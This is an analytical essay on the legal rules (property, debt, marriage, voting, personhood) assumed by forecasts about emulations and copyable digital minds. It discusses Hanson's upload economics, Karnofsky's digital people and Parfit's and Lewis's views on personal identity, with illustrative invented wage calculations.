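# Background institutions in forecasts about digital minds that copy or fork

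## What a forecast about copied minds has to assume

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, including AI systems and emulations. An emulation, also called an "em" or "upload", is a digital mind made by modelling a particular human brain closely enough that the result behaves as that person would. Both terms apply whether or not the mind is conscious. Nobody can make an emulation today, but economists and philosophers have been forecasting the effects of emulations since at least 1994, when the economist Robin Hanson published an essay on the subject.

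Forecasts about copied minds concern wages, population, growth and political power. They also depend on rules that the forecaster may never mention: who owns what after a copy appears, who is married to whom, who votes, and who counts as a person in law. A background institution is a rule of this kind that the forecaster takes as given. Two people who agree completely about the technology can make different forecasts because they assume different rules.

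The rules work less well for digital minds because an operator can do things to software that nobody can do to a human being. The operator can save the complete state of an instance (one running process of a digital mind) to a file, restore it later, start more instances from the same file, run them faster or slower, and delete them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes some consequences. An operator who deletes one mind can immediately replace it with a fully mature one, whereas producing a human baby takes nine months. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people do, given enough hardware. And if producers keep adding minds until each one earns only what it costs to run, wages could fall so low that a human being might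 not survive on them.

### A fork and a copy

Suppose that Ruth is an emulation with a husband, a flat and a mortgage. At three o'clock this afternoon she forks, meaning that she becomes two women who both remember her whole life up to then and go on to live separate lives.

Suppose instead that Ruth saves her state today and carries on as before. Next year somebody starts fifty instances from the file. Each is a copy, meaning an instance that starts from a saved state, at any later time and alongside any number of others. Each wakes up believing it is still the day Ruth saved her state. Ruth may have sold the flat, left her husband or died since then, and none of the fifty knows. Some may run for decades, while others may do an afternoon's work and stop before they differ noticeably from one another.

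Writers use "copy" and "fork" loosely, and one thought experiment often covers both cases. In *The Duplicator*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a machine that reproduces a person either as they are now or as they were at an earlier date, such as himself as of 1 January 2015. The difference hardly matters for an estimate of total output, because either case adds a worker, but it matters a good deal for the law. Ruth can plan for a fork by deciding at noon who will take the flat, and both women will remember deciding. She can also leave instructions for the file, but she does not know how many instances will start from it, when they will start, or whether the person who starts them will be a stranger who bought or stole the file.

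The two cases also differ over who is the original, meaning the instance that the rules treat as the one that existed before the copying. After the fork, neither woman has an obviously better claim to be the original. After the fifty copies start up, the Ruth who carried on has a very good claim, but if she has died, the fifty have equal claims. All the instances that descend from one mind make up a copy family, which Hanson calls a "clan".

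### One body, one person

Judges and officials seldom have to decide which of several people is the one who holds a right, because each human body houses one person for life and nobody can copy that person. Under property law, an owner still owns her flat the next morning because she is the same person as the night before. Marriage joins one person to one other. Each adult gets one vote, and the electoral roll grows slowly because a new voter takes nearly two decades to raise. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, for example to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A human ordinarily acquires it at birth and loses it at death.

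Existing law has some near-exceptions. Companies are legal persons without bodies, and they can merge and divide, but they do so under statutes that legislators wrote for that purpose. Identical twins come from a single embryo, but the embryo divides long before there is any property, spouse or vote to dispute, whereas Ruth divides in the middle of her adult life.

| Institution | What it relies on | After Ruth's fork | After fifty copies start from her file |
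|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Today's owner is the same single person as yesterday's | Which woman owns the flat, and which owes the mortgage? | Do the fifty own anything, and who owns their wages and the file? |
| Marriage | A spouse is one person | Is the husband married to both women, to one, or to neither? | Is he married to fifty people who remember a marriage that Ruth may since have ended? |
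| Voting | Each body holds one voter, and new voters arrive slowly | Do the two women have two votes? | Can whoever pays for fifty instances obtain fifty votes? |
| Legal personhood | A person begins once and ends once | Do both women continue Ruth's legal existence, or does one of them begin a new one? | Is an instance that runs for an afternoon a person in law, and is stopping it a killing? |

The last column mostly concerns numbers and timing, and existing rules look weakest there. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post that invites suggestions for democracy among emulations, starts with the case of one person whom others can copy "again and again". Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production.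 They also think a universal basic income would require limits on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run.

In the same paper, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that related instances of an AI system could share some rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or reputation. They reason that courts already hold a man of sixty responsible for what he did at thirty, and that two instances may be more closely related than those two stages of one human life. Sharing might work tolerably for a patent, but it is harder to see how it would work for a marriage or a prison sentence.

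### Which of them is Ruth?

A court trying to resolve the legal questions by deciding which instance is really Ruth would get little help from philosophers, who have worked for decades on a surgical version of that problem.

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, uses a case from David Wiggins in which a surgeon divides a man's brain and houses each half in a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Either he does not survive, or he survives as one of them, or he survives as both. The first answer is hard to accept because he would have survived if the surgeon had transplanted one half and destroyed the other. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second answer fails because the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one person rather than the other. On the third answer, if he is each of them, then they must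 be the same person, yet they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise one another if they met.

One could say that the two people together make up a third, who is the original man. Parfit replies by imagining that the two fight a duel. He asks whether three people are then fighting, and whether the death of one would be both a murder and a suicide.

He gives up the belief that the question must have an answer. Nobody thinks there has to be a fact about whether England was the same nation after 1066. On this view, what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which means that the later person's memories, character and intentions grow out of the earlier person's. One person can be continuous in this way with two later people, but cannot be identical with both. Regarding division as death would be like regarding a drug that doubled your years of life as death,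 the only difference being that after division the extra years run side by side. Karpus and Strasser start from this argument when they ask when a digital replica of somebody could count as an extension of that person.

David Lewis kept identity by counting two persons from the start, who shared their early life as two numbered highways may share a stretch of road. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, also considers a case very close to Ruth's file. Under a scheme of "survival insurance", which he takes from Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*, technicians record your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, play the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. Lewis places the division at the moment of recording, so one person dies in the accident and the other resumes life in a new body after a gap. Restoring a saved state is then a fork with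 an interruption, and the same theory covers both of Ruth's cases.

Lewis brings in the insurance to answer Parfit's 1976 objection that the man who dies soon after the division does not survive just because somebody who once shared his stages lives on. Lewis replies that before the recording the two persons have only one set of thoughts between them, so neither can wish for his own survival in particular. They can wish that at least one of them survives, or that both do. The insurance satisfies only the first wish, and Lewis argues that anyone who would be fairly content with the scheme has mainly that wish.

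By Lewis's count, if Ruth carries on and fifty copies of her start next year, fifty-one persons share her life today. If nobody ever opens the file, there is only one. A registrar therefore couldn't list the flat's owners today, because their number depends on what somebody does next year.

A court still has to rule, and Parfit leaves room for this when he remarks that some people do not believe there must be an answer about identity but do believe that "we must decide upon an answer". *You & Yours* (Cushing 2020) is a comic fable about such a ruling. An alien machine duplicates a rich man, Horace Dent, and his younger brother sues for the inheritance. The brother's lawyer argues that two people cannot both be Horace, so Horace is gone. The duplicates reply first with Lewis's view, that they were two persons sharing a past, and then with Parfit's, that a double success is no failure. The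 lawyer asks how a court that accepts shared pasts could know that the claimants will not split again. The judge rules that Horace has ceased to exist and awards a third of the estate to each duplicate and a third to the brother.

None of the arguments in the courtroom supports dividing the estate into thirds. The brother should inherit everything if Horace is gone and the duplicates are strangers, and nothing if they are continuations of Horace. The fable isn't evidence about real courts, but it fairly represents the task. The judge needs a rule for dividing the estate, and she can adopt one without deciding which man is Horace.

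### What a growth forecast takes for granted

Karnofsky's essays show how much a forecaster can derive from copying, and how many rules the forecaster assumes in doing so. *The Duplicator* relies only on the ability to copy people. In standard growth models, more people have more ideas, ideas raise output per person, and if higher output also leads to more people, growth accelerates. Higher output stopped leading to more people when richer societies began to have fewer children. Copying would restore that link, because a copy needs no childhood. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the last century. With duplication, Karnofsky argues, it could double every year or every month until it approached physical limits. He grants that economists dispute how well such models fit the historical record, and that the feedback loop works only if the population grows faster than new ideas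 become harder to find.

In his example, a hundred people produce 100 units of resources, making one duplicate takes 10 units, and the hundred people's ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent. In the second year, 110 people therefore produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all. The figures soon grow too large for his spreadsheet, whereas a version in which population grows only exponentially runs for about a thousand years without this problem.

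The example assumes that all 100 units of output are available for making duplicates, regardless of who owns them. If people own their wages and choose to spend only a tenth of them on copying, the first year yields one duplicate instead of ten, and second-year output is about 106. If the law requires whoever makes a copy to provide for it, and this doubles the price to 20 units, the first year yields five duplicates, and second-year output is about 110. Both changes slow the feedback loop without removing it, which matters because a forecast that an economy will double in a month rather than a decade is mainly a claim about speed.

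*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) applies the argument to software. Its central case of a digital person is a computer simulation of a specific human in a virtual environment, but the term covers any digital entity with human rights and at least human ability. Digital people could run much faster than humans. They could also make temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to keep costs down. Karnofsky assumes from the start that digital people are conscious and have human rights.

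The companion piece, Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, describes one possible set of rules in some detail. Under these rules, digital people have full legal rights and are not the property of their creators or of the company that owns the server. Each starts with money in a bank account and a prepaid contract that keeps them running for a long time, for example until at least 100 years after the birth of the biological person they came from. They can marry, and they can copy themselves if they can secure a similar guarantee for the copy, which owes its creator nothing.

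Karnofsky adds that nothing else in the piece depends on this story. He is probably right about the broad claim that copying would raise output, and he points out that digital people would be just as productive if they turned out not to be conscious. Some of his more specific examples depend more on the rules. He suggests that a digital person could make hundreds of copies of herself to attack a problem in different ways, "then keep only the most successful version". Either somebody has to pay for the hundreds who did not succeed, or the copies lack the contracts for decades of life that the FAQ gives them.

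It is also unclear why a copy that owes its creator nothing would do the work. Karnofsky's footnote suggests that the copy may share the goal, receive a comfortable retirement in return, or regard itself and its creator as the same person. The creator can also examine her own state of mind before the copying, since the copy will begin with the same one. These conjectures about psychology are reasonable, and they are strongest just after the copying. They are weaker for a copy started from a years-old file to work for a creator who has since changed her mind about the project.

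Karnofsky also describes the opposite rule, under which whoever owns a server can run whatever they like on it, including copies of anyone. People could then experiment on copies, force them to work, or release them for others to abuse. Output might grow at least as fast under this rule as under the other, because nobody would have to pay wages or fund retirements. A forecaster could not tell the two societies apart from the growth rate alone.

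Karnofsky leaves other rules open. The digital people in his scenario marry and copy themselves, but he does not say whether the copy of a married person is married. He worries about a race in which people make as many copies of themselves as possible to take over the population, and people would have much more reason to join that race if every copy could vote. He says that a digital copy of him would "sort of" be him, and in *What counts as death?* he says that his view of identity is the same basic idea as Parfit's. That is enough for estimating total output, but a bank could not use it to decide whose account to debit.

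### Why there is no neutral starting point

A forecast about the earnings of copied minds has to assume something about law. An estimate of what fifty copies of Ruth will earn is of little use until someone says who receives the money. If the forecast gives no rule, readers will supply one, and most will take it from present law. Present law offers two incompatible answers, because each copy owns her wages if the copies are workers, but the wages belong to whoever owns or licenses the software if they are programs. Readers often choose between these answers based on the forecaster's wording, since "digital people" suggests workers and "running copies of a model" suggests programs.

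Authors can assume present law even when they are trying not to. Bostrom and Shulman warn at the start of their paper that applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. Yet a critic complains, in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, that some of their proposals read like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights adapted to new circumstances, without noticing that its basic categories may no longer fit. The complaint is not entirely fair, since the paper proposes shared rights for related instances and special rules for reproduction. But the habit is real. Nearly all existing rights are assigned per person, so an author who writes about the rights of a digital mind has usually assumed, without arguing for it, how many persons there are.

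A forecast that does not assume present law may instead assume the laws its author would prefer. Karnofsky says that he skewed his scenario towards the optimistic side so that it would not immediately become a dystopia, and he credits the good outcome to "prescient regulation". Readers can therefore consider what the scenario would look like without that regulation. If he had described the same contented population without mentioning regulation, they could not have told which parts of the picture came from the technology and which from his hopes for the law.

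## Property and debt: Hanson's copied lawyer of 1994

Hanson (1994) states the property rule of *If Uploads Come First* in a single, easily missed sentence. He asks what would happen if engineers learned to emulate human brains before anyone could write a program of human-level intelligence from scratch. He compares emulation to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the software works. The rest of the essay is mostly labour economics. Because a copied adult can start work at once, the workforce can grow as fast as factories produce hardware, provided somebody pays for it.

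### The offer

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She does not care whether the world contains more people like herself, so she only has to consider how the copy would fare. Hanson adds, "for simplicity", that the original would keep all unique possessions and exclusive associations, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy would start from scratch.

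The lawyer might plausibly agree if she thinks the copy will find life worth living. The copy can earn a lawyer's wages, and the lawyer accepts if those wages, plus interest on any wealth the copy starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. That starting wealth can be zero or even negative. When wages are far enough above the minimum, a copy can borrow the price of her own brain and body, repay the loan from her earnings and still be glad to exist. The lender might be the original or a stranger, and might share the risk as an investor would.

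Hanson next supposes that the lawyer has preferences about being copied. She may enjoy the company of her copies, but she will probably dislike competing with them for work. These preferences determine the lowest expected income at which she will agree to another copy. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she and her copies, who share her preferences, keep making more. Most lawyers may refuse to reason this way, but a few who accept it are enough to bring wages for contract lawyers down to near the lowest that any of those few will accept, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work even though the profession has grown, and copies of one lawyer make up a large fraction of it.

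Several things could slow the process. Early uploads lack ordinary bodies, people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, and a family of near-identical minds may run short of ideas in creative trades. Hanson thinks copies could still enter a trade in which nobody has uploaded, since they could borrow to pay for training as well as hardware.

### What "from scratch" includes

If each copy had a claim to part of the lawyer's home or job, she would have a good reason to refuse the offer. Hanson removes that reason by leaving everything with the original. The copy becomes a new worker with no assets who needs a job. The household could be divided in other ways, but the resulting labour market would be less simple.

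Hanson's list contains only things that a person would want to keep, and he does not mention the lawyer's existing debts. A copy who starts from scratch owes nothing on the lawyer's mortgage. The bank is left with one debtor, whose wages are about to fall, so it would have good reason to add a clause to the mortgage that forbids copying. Hanson also does not mention the lawyer's licence to practise. If the licence is one of the lawyer's exclusive associations, the copy cannot lawfully do the only work she knows, and copying has no effect on lawyers' wages until the copy qualifies again. He must be assuming that the copy can practise straight away.

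The copy also has the lawyer's training, a valuable asset that Hanson lets her use without charge. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a set of copies may earn its living mainly from the intellectual property the copies embody. An unnamed reader goes further in a comment on *Ems Like Alters?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. The reader suggests that the "blueprint" of a good mind would be the scarce factor in an economy of emulations, as land was in farming societies, and that its owner would collect the rents. The outcome would then be "extremely sensitive to the allocation of property rights". This is plausible for an exceptional mind, but an ordinary lawyer who charged her copies a royalty would soon lose work to the copies of a rival who charged nothing.

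The argument depends on three more rules. Copies must own their wages, because otherwise it would not matter to them whether the wages covered their needs. Courts must enforce loans to copies, or nobody will lend. The state must let people make as many copies as they can finance.

Hanson later defended his choice of such permissive rules in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book. Hanson replies that economists usually begin with a model with little regulation, because it is the simplest, and then vary it to see what each policy would do. He denies that starting with such a model amounts to recommending it.

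It also matters when the copy is made. A copy made just after the lawyer accepts the offer remembers agreeing to the terms, as both women would after a fork. But Hanson also considers that uploads might lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, and that investors would then train younger backups instead. If a copy starts from a ten-year-old file, somebody else has arranged the loan for her hardware, using a wage forecast she has never seen. Her idea of an acceptable income may also date from a time when lawyers were well paid.

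### When copying stops

The stopping point can be written as an equation. Let w be the yearly wage, m the minimum income at which the most willing upload agrees to a copy, h the yearly cost of hardware including loan repayments, and t any yearly tax on each copy. If copies start with no wealth, copying goes on until

w = m + h + t.

While the wage w is higher than the right-hand side, one more copy can pay for her hardware and the tax and still have more than she needs. Once the two sides are equal, another copy would push the wage too low to cover all three.

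Hanson gives no figures, so the numbers that follow are invented. Let n be the size of the workforce as a multiple of its size before copying, and let the wage be 100 divided by the square root of n. This curve belongs to a family Hanson mentions in a footnote, in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and of other capital. Here capital is fixed, total output is 200 times the square root of n, and workers and capital owners each receive half. Let minimum income be 20 and hardware cost 5.

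Without a tax, copying stops when the wage reaches 25. The square root of n is then 4, so the workforce is 16 times its original size. With a yearly tax of 10 per copy, copying stops at a wage of 35, when the workforce is about 8 times its original size. If other people own the copies and give them only upkeep worth 10, each copy costs its owner 15, including 5 for hardware. Copying then stops at a wage of 15, when the workforce is about 44 times its original size.

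| Rule (invented numbers) | Wage when copying stops | Workforce multiple | Total output | What a copy lives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 100 | 1 | 200 | – |
| Copies own their wages, no tax | 25 | 16 | 800 | 20 |
| Copies own their wages, tax of 10 each | 35 | about 8 | about 570 | 20 |
| Others own the copies | 15 | about 44 | about 1,330 | 10 |

The multiples depend heavily on the shape of the wage curve. If the wage fell with the cube root of the workforce instead of the square root, copying without a tax would stop at 64 times rather than 16, but the order of the three rules would stay the same.

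Ownership produces the largest workforce in this example because an owned copy cannot refuse to live on 10. If the law made owners provide 20, they would stop at 16 times, just as free uploads do. Free uploads could also reach 44 times if one competent lawyer had a minimum income of 10, and each copy would then have the same amount to live on as an owned one. Hanson expects falling wages to favour uploads who value life even when it is hard, and investors looking for safe borrowers to seek them out. Bostrom and Shulman do not regard informed consent as a reliable safeguard, because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

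The results also assume that many uploads or many owners decide separately, each ignoring how one more copy affects everyone else's wage. A single firm that owned the entire workforce would account for this effect and stop at about 11 times. A single family of free copies that supplied all the labour and wanted to maximise its total income above its members' needs would stop at 4 times and earn a wage of 50. Hanson notes that some families might centralise their copying decisions to control prices, a possibility he takes much further in his later book.

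### A duty to share

Suppose the law gave every copy an equal share of her parent's wealth. The equation can't represent the cost of this as a single number, because it depends on how much the parent owns. A rich lawyer would lose half her fortune to the first copy and have a third left after the second. She would stop early unless she thought of the copies' money as her own. The few copies she made would be comfortable, and the interest on their shares would let them accept lower wages than other copies could.

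The duty to share would not restrain a lawyer with no savings. A few willing uploads are enough to bring wages down, so the workforce might still grow to about 16 times its original size, with nearly all the copies descended from people who had owned nothing. Rich lawyers could also avoid the duty by putting their assets into a trust before copying themselves. The rule would probably affect whose copies fill the profession more than how many there are.

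Shulman and Bostrom mention two rules that would also restrain poor parents. A creator might have to post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs, or the state might issue a limited quota of reproduction permits. A bond slows copying only if the law prevents the creator and the lender from passing its cost on to the copy. If a lender can post the bond and then recover the money from the copy's wages, the copy again starts life in debt, and copying stops at the same point as before.

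### Lending to a family

A new copy is a risky borrower because she owns nothing. If she fails to pay, the lender can evict her from her hardware, but that recovers only the price of a used machine. Hanson suggests two remedies. Lenders could refuse credit to any upload if another copy in her family had defaulted on purpose, or they could lend to the family as a whole. He points out that the law would have to allow both.

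In a footnote on crime, Hanson returns to shared liability and says that holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does would be viable, though perhaps not optimal. Where the punishment is a fine, families could use insurance so that their members don't depend on one another in this way. Insurance could also cover a family's debts. If one copy in a hundred failed each year to repay a debt of 50, a fair premium would be 0.5 per copy. In the invented example, this would raise the stopping wage from 25 to 25.5 and reduce the workforce from 16 times to a little over 15.

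But insurance is this cheap only when failures are independent, and in a copy family they often would not be, because the members have the same skills, work in the same trade and probably trusted the same forecast. If too many copies entered the market and lawyers' wages fell to 20, no copy could repay her loan without living below her minimum. The whole family might default together, leaving no solvent members whose premiums could cover the losses. Refusing credit after a deliberate default would discourage dishonesty, but it would not protect the lender from a bad forecast.

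Shared liability is even riskier for a family of copies with a file in storage, because its members don't know how many of them there will be next year. Hanson warns that an upload who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies forced to work as slaves. Under a strict rule of family liability, the lawful members would be liable for the actions and debts of all those copies.

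### Taxes, wage laws and ownership

Hanson expects voters to react strongly against competition from "machine-people". If politicians are forced to act, he thinks they should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the proceeds to the people who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than with untaxed copying but faster than with none. In the invented example, output reaches about 570 under the tax, 800 without it and 200 under a ban.

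The tax also raises about 72 per original worker, since there are about seven copies for each one and every copy pays 10. Someone who used to earn 100 now earns 35, but her share of the revenue brings her income to about 107. This compensates her even if she owns no capital, although the money comes from copies who each live on 20. Hanson concedes in a footnote that if one counts each copy separately, the tax falls on the poor and the money goes to the relatively rich.

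Hughes would rather use the familiar tools of labour law, including minimum wages and limits on working hours. In Hanson and Hughes, Hanson answers that any law that raised upload wages a lot would prevent most uploads from existing. In the example, a legal minimum wage of 50 would stop copying at 4 times the workforce. Hughes accepts the point and is not troubled by it. He compares such laws to compulsory schooling, which also reduced the economic incentive to have children, and he argues that potential people have no rights. Hanson sees the lost lives as a harm, because he thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living.

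Hanson also doubts a state could enforce the law. Suppose the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. He can hire them lawfully for $1 million a year, or he can make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies presumably won't complain. Inspectors might therefore have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hanson finds it hard to imagine a government raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. In Hanson and Hughes, Hughes agrees that the rules would have to be global, but he thinks monitoring will become cheaper and voters should decide how much of it to accept.

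The case of John Smith also depends on whether the law counts his copies as his employees, which neither man discusses. A minimum wage protects employees, and the copies may not qualify. If the law treated them as partners in a family firm, the arrangement would be legal and he would not need to hide it.

Hanson warns against treating uploads as property because he thinks it could lead them to rebel. In his view, groups that live and trade with everybody else seldom rebel, whereas slaves and sharply segregated classes often have. Taxing uploads especially heavily or treating them as "just software someone owns" might therefore be especially unwise. Hanson does not claim that ownership would make the economy smaller, and in the invented example output is two-thirds higher when other people own the copies. Anyone who expected to own copies would have a strong financial motive to oppose letting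 them keep their wages. A forecast in which copies keep their wages therefore needs an explanation of why these prospective owners fail to prevent this.

### Who holds the assets

Hanson claims that if governments allow uploading and copying, "it is possible to make almost everyone better off". Ordinary people would lose most of their earning power, but total wealth would rise. People who held an average amount of every kind of capital, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, would gain more than they lost, and could stop working and still grow richer.

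In the example, anyone who owns enough capital gains from copying. Before copying, output per original worker is 200, with 100 going to wages and 100 to owners of capital. When untaxed copying stops, owners receive 400 per original worker. A person with an average holding goes from 200 to 425 if she continues to work for 25 a year, and to 400 if she stops. A person with no capital goes from 100 to 25, which may keep an upload running but might not feed a human. Someone who keeps working breaks even with a quarter of the average holding.

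Many people own far less than that. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the bottom half of American households held 1.1 per cent of these assets in the first quarter of 2026, or about one forty-fifth of an average holding each. If all capital were distributed this way, a typical member of that half's income would fall from about 102 to 34. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of all American wealth in the third quarter of 2025. Affluent households are also more exposed to shares. These comparisons are rough, because the figure for shares leaves out houses and pension rights, and land might become much more valuable in an economy four times as large. Still, without some transfer, the gains would go mainly to people who are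 already rich.

Hanson is aware of the condition. He advises readers to diversify, complains that tax law encourages people to put too much of their wealth into real estate, and proposes letting workers exchange a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He also expects that some will not do so and will later ask politicians to fix the mistake. Workers would have to make the exchange early. A worker who expects to earn 100 a year for decades can sell a share of those wages, but once investors expect copying to begin soon, they will pay her only for a share of 25 a year. So the proposal helps most while few people believe the forecast, when few workers would see a reason to use it.

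Hughes says most people have little confidence that they would end up better off, and he favours a guaranteed basic income. Hanson repeatedly asks him who would pay and who would receive. Copies have the lowest income per head, but a family with a million copies is very rich when counted as one unit. Some humans may be poorer than any copy relative to what they need to survive. Hughes first answers that money should go from rich to poor, but later grants in Hanson and Hughes that deciding whether a clan is one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones is a serious problem. Hanson leans towards counting copies separately because he expects them to diverge quickly.

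Counting copies separately makes a basic income very expensive. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a population able to grow by copying would have "effectively insatiable" claims to transfers. In the example, a basic income of 10 for everyone, copies included, lowers the wage a copy needs from 25 to 15. Copying then continues until the workforce is about 44 times its original size, the same as under ownership, and the payments absorb a third of total output. A government could avoid this by paying only the originals, but it would need a way to identify them.

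## Ownership within a group of copies: Hanson and Shulman on brain emulations

In his 1994 essay, Hanson pictured each copy as a separate worker with her own wages and loan. He wrote little about what the members of a copy family might own together until his book-length forecast of 2016. By then Carl Shulman had argued that the most successful families would have little use for internal property rights, because their members would care more about the family's aims than about their own survival. Hanson and Shulman largely agree about the technology and how fierce the competition would be, but they disagree about whether enforceable agreements or shared loyalties would keep a million copies of one person working together.

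### The baseline of "The Age of Em"

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers can emulate human brains and copy the emulations or run them at different speeds, but don't understand brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. He then works out what standard findings from physics, economics and the other social sciences imply for a society of such minds.

Hanson forecasts a few hot, dense cities that hold billions or perhaps trillions of brain emulations, or "ems". A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Most ems descend from about a thousand people, and competition lowers wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Humans can no longer earn wages, but most live comfortably on their investments. The era may last only a year or two in human time, though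 ems would experience it as millennia.

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that he mainly tries to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be", and that he wants a simple baseline from which variations are easy to project. Where a detail is uncertain, he picks either the most likely value or the simplest one, and he gives competitive markets with low regulation as an example. Assuming low regulation because it is the most likely outcome is a political forecast, which needs evidence. If he assumes it only for simplicity, readers should expect wages and populations to differ from the book's wherever governments intervene. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson gave simplicity as the reason.

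Hanson described his method more fully in May 2015, in a funding proposal to the Future of Life Institute that accompanies George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*. He classes the book as positive analysis, which predicts likely outcomes, rather than normative analysis, which recommends some choices over others. He assumes a "multipolar" world in which many independent actors have influence and no single actor or tight coalition dominates. His work on emulations had been "mostly opportunistic and qualitative", because formal models are slow and narrow by comparison. He had concentrated on the period after emulations arrive. He expected the transition to be abrupt and hard to forecast, because a partial emulation has little economic value.

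Legislators and courts would have to decide during the transition whether an em can own her wages or veto copies of herself. A forecast that begins after the transition takes those decisions as already made.

The baseline also requires emulations to arrive while other AI is still less than halfway to human ability. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed this in a 2016 book review on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He complained that Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson relied instead on informal conversations with experts, who told him that their fields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years. The assumption looks much weaker now than in 2016, since AI software has advanced quickly and nobody has emulated a human brain. The arguments about ownership could still apply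 to other minds that an operator can copy, but Hanson and Shulman both reason from human psychology, which other software may not share.

### An hour's work

Hanson uses "spur" for a copy of an em that does a task of a few hours and then either ends or retires to a far slower speed. For example, Ruth, an em who has to check a long lease, could make a copy at nine o'clock who reads the lease, writes a page of notes and ends at ten. Hanson expects that most ems will be spurs at any one time.

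Many spur tasks would take about an hour of the em's own time. Hanson bases this on fatigue research, which Alexander quotes, showing that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers about ten times as fast during rest. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. An em who works twelve hours a day at an average of 80 per cent of her best does the equivalent of 9.6 peak hours of work for every 24 hours of hardware time. A series of fresh copies of her rested self, each running for an hour, does 24, or two and a half times as much. However, anything a spur learns but doesn't put in her notes is lost when she ends.

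Alexander describes a more elaborate version in which one em takes a holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, who work for twenty-four hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work cheerfully, while the employer pays for one holidaymaker per thousand workers. The employer needs a saved state that it can start as often as it likes, not just a single fork.

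Hanson thinks an em deciding whether to end a spur would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?" Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his view that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is "a rather small loss", and the reviewer responds, "Really?" But the forecast requires only that some people agree with Hanson, because employers will copy those people and the others will find little work.

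### What the family owns and owes

Hanson expects copy families to trust their own members more than human families or identical twins do, so the family raises money, bargains over wages, buys goods and takes part in politics as a unit. Families buy into the firms where their members work, which gives the firm and the family reasons to trust each other. Families are also legally liable for what their members do, so they regulate members' behaviour and protect the family's reputation.

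Hanson leaves open who owns an em (a brain emulation). He says many legal regimes could govern the making of copies, and his later results depend mainly on people creating ems for jobs worth a few times the cost of the ems' hardware. That condition could hold whether ems own themselves or other people own them. He expects most ems to fear "mind theft", the piracy he had warned about in 1994.

In *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, Hanson argues that a more competitive world needs better enforcement, since competition rewards successful cheating as well as honest success. Copying gives courts new tools. They could infer what an em knew and intended from an archived copy saved just before the event, and Hanson thinks ems could afford to save one every five minutes of their own time. A police spur could read all of somebody's private data and, if it found no offence, report only that before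 ending. If an erased em left no instructions, a court could ask a close copy what the erased em would have wanted. Hanson also warns that copy families may form even stronger coalitions than human families, so legal decisions may need more protection from politics.

The baseline therefore has light regulation of what people may agree to and strict enforcement of their agreements, and some of its results depend on both.

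| Result | What the law has to do | Regulation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages near the cost of hardware | Enforce loans and protect hardware from theft | Limits on copying, or a minimum wage |
| Spurs do most of the work | Hold a copy to terms that her original accepted | A rule that ending a spur is killing, or a right to a full life |
| Families keep their members honest | Make the whole family liable | None, since this result needs more regulation |
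| Output doubles every month | Protect investors | Zoning and slow building permits |

Hanson's account of police spurs and archived evidence depends much less on weak regulation. A government that banned spurs in ordinary work could still license them for its detectives.

The effect of a rule on ending spurs depends heavily on the speed of retirement it requires and the return on savings. Suppose the law required whoever makes a spur to pay for her permanent retirement. In Alexander's example, a year of hardware at full speed costs $100 and savings earn 1 per cent, so an em with $10 can run for ever at a thousandth of full speed. A spur who works for an hour uses about a cent's worth of hardware, and nobody would spend $10 to retire her. At a millionth of full speed, she would experience roughly thirty seconds of retirement a year, and the endowment would fall to one cent. That would still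 nearly double the cost of the spur and reduce her advantage over an ordinary worker from about 2.5 times to 1.3. If savings earned 10 per cent, the endowment would be a tenth of a cent, and employers would barely notice the law.

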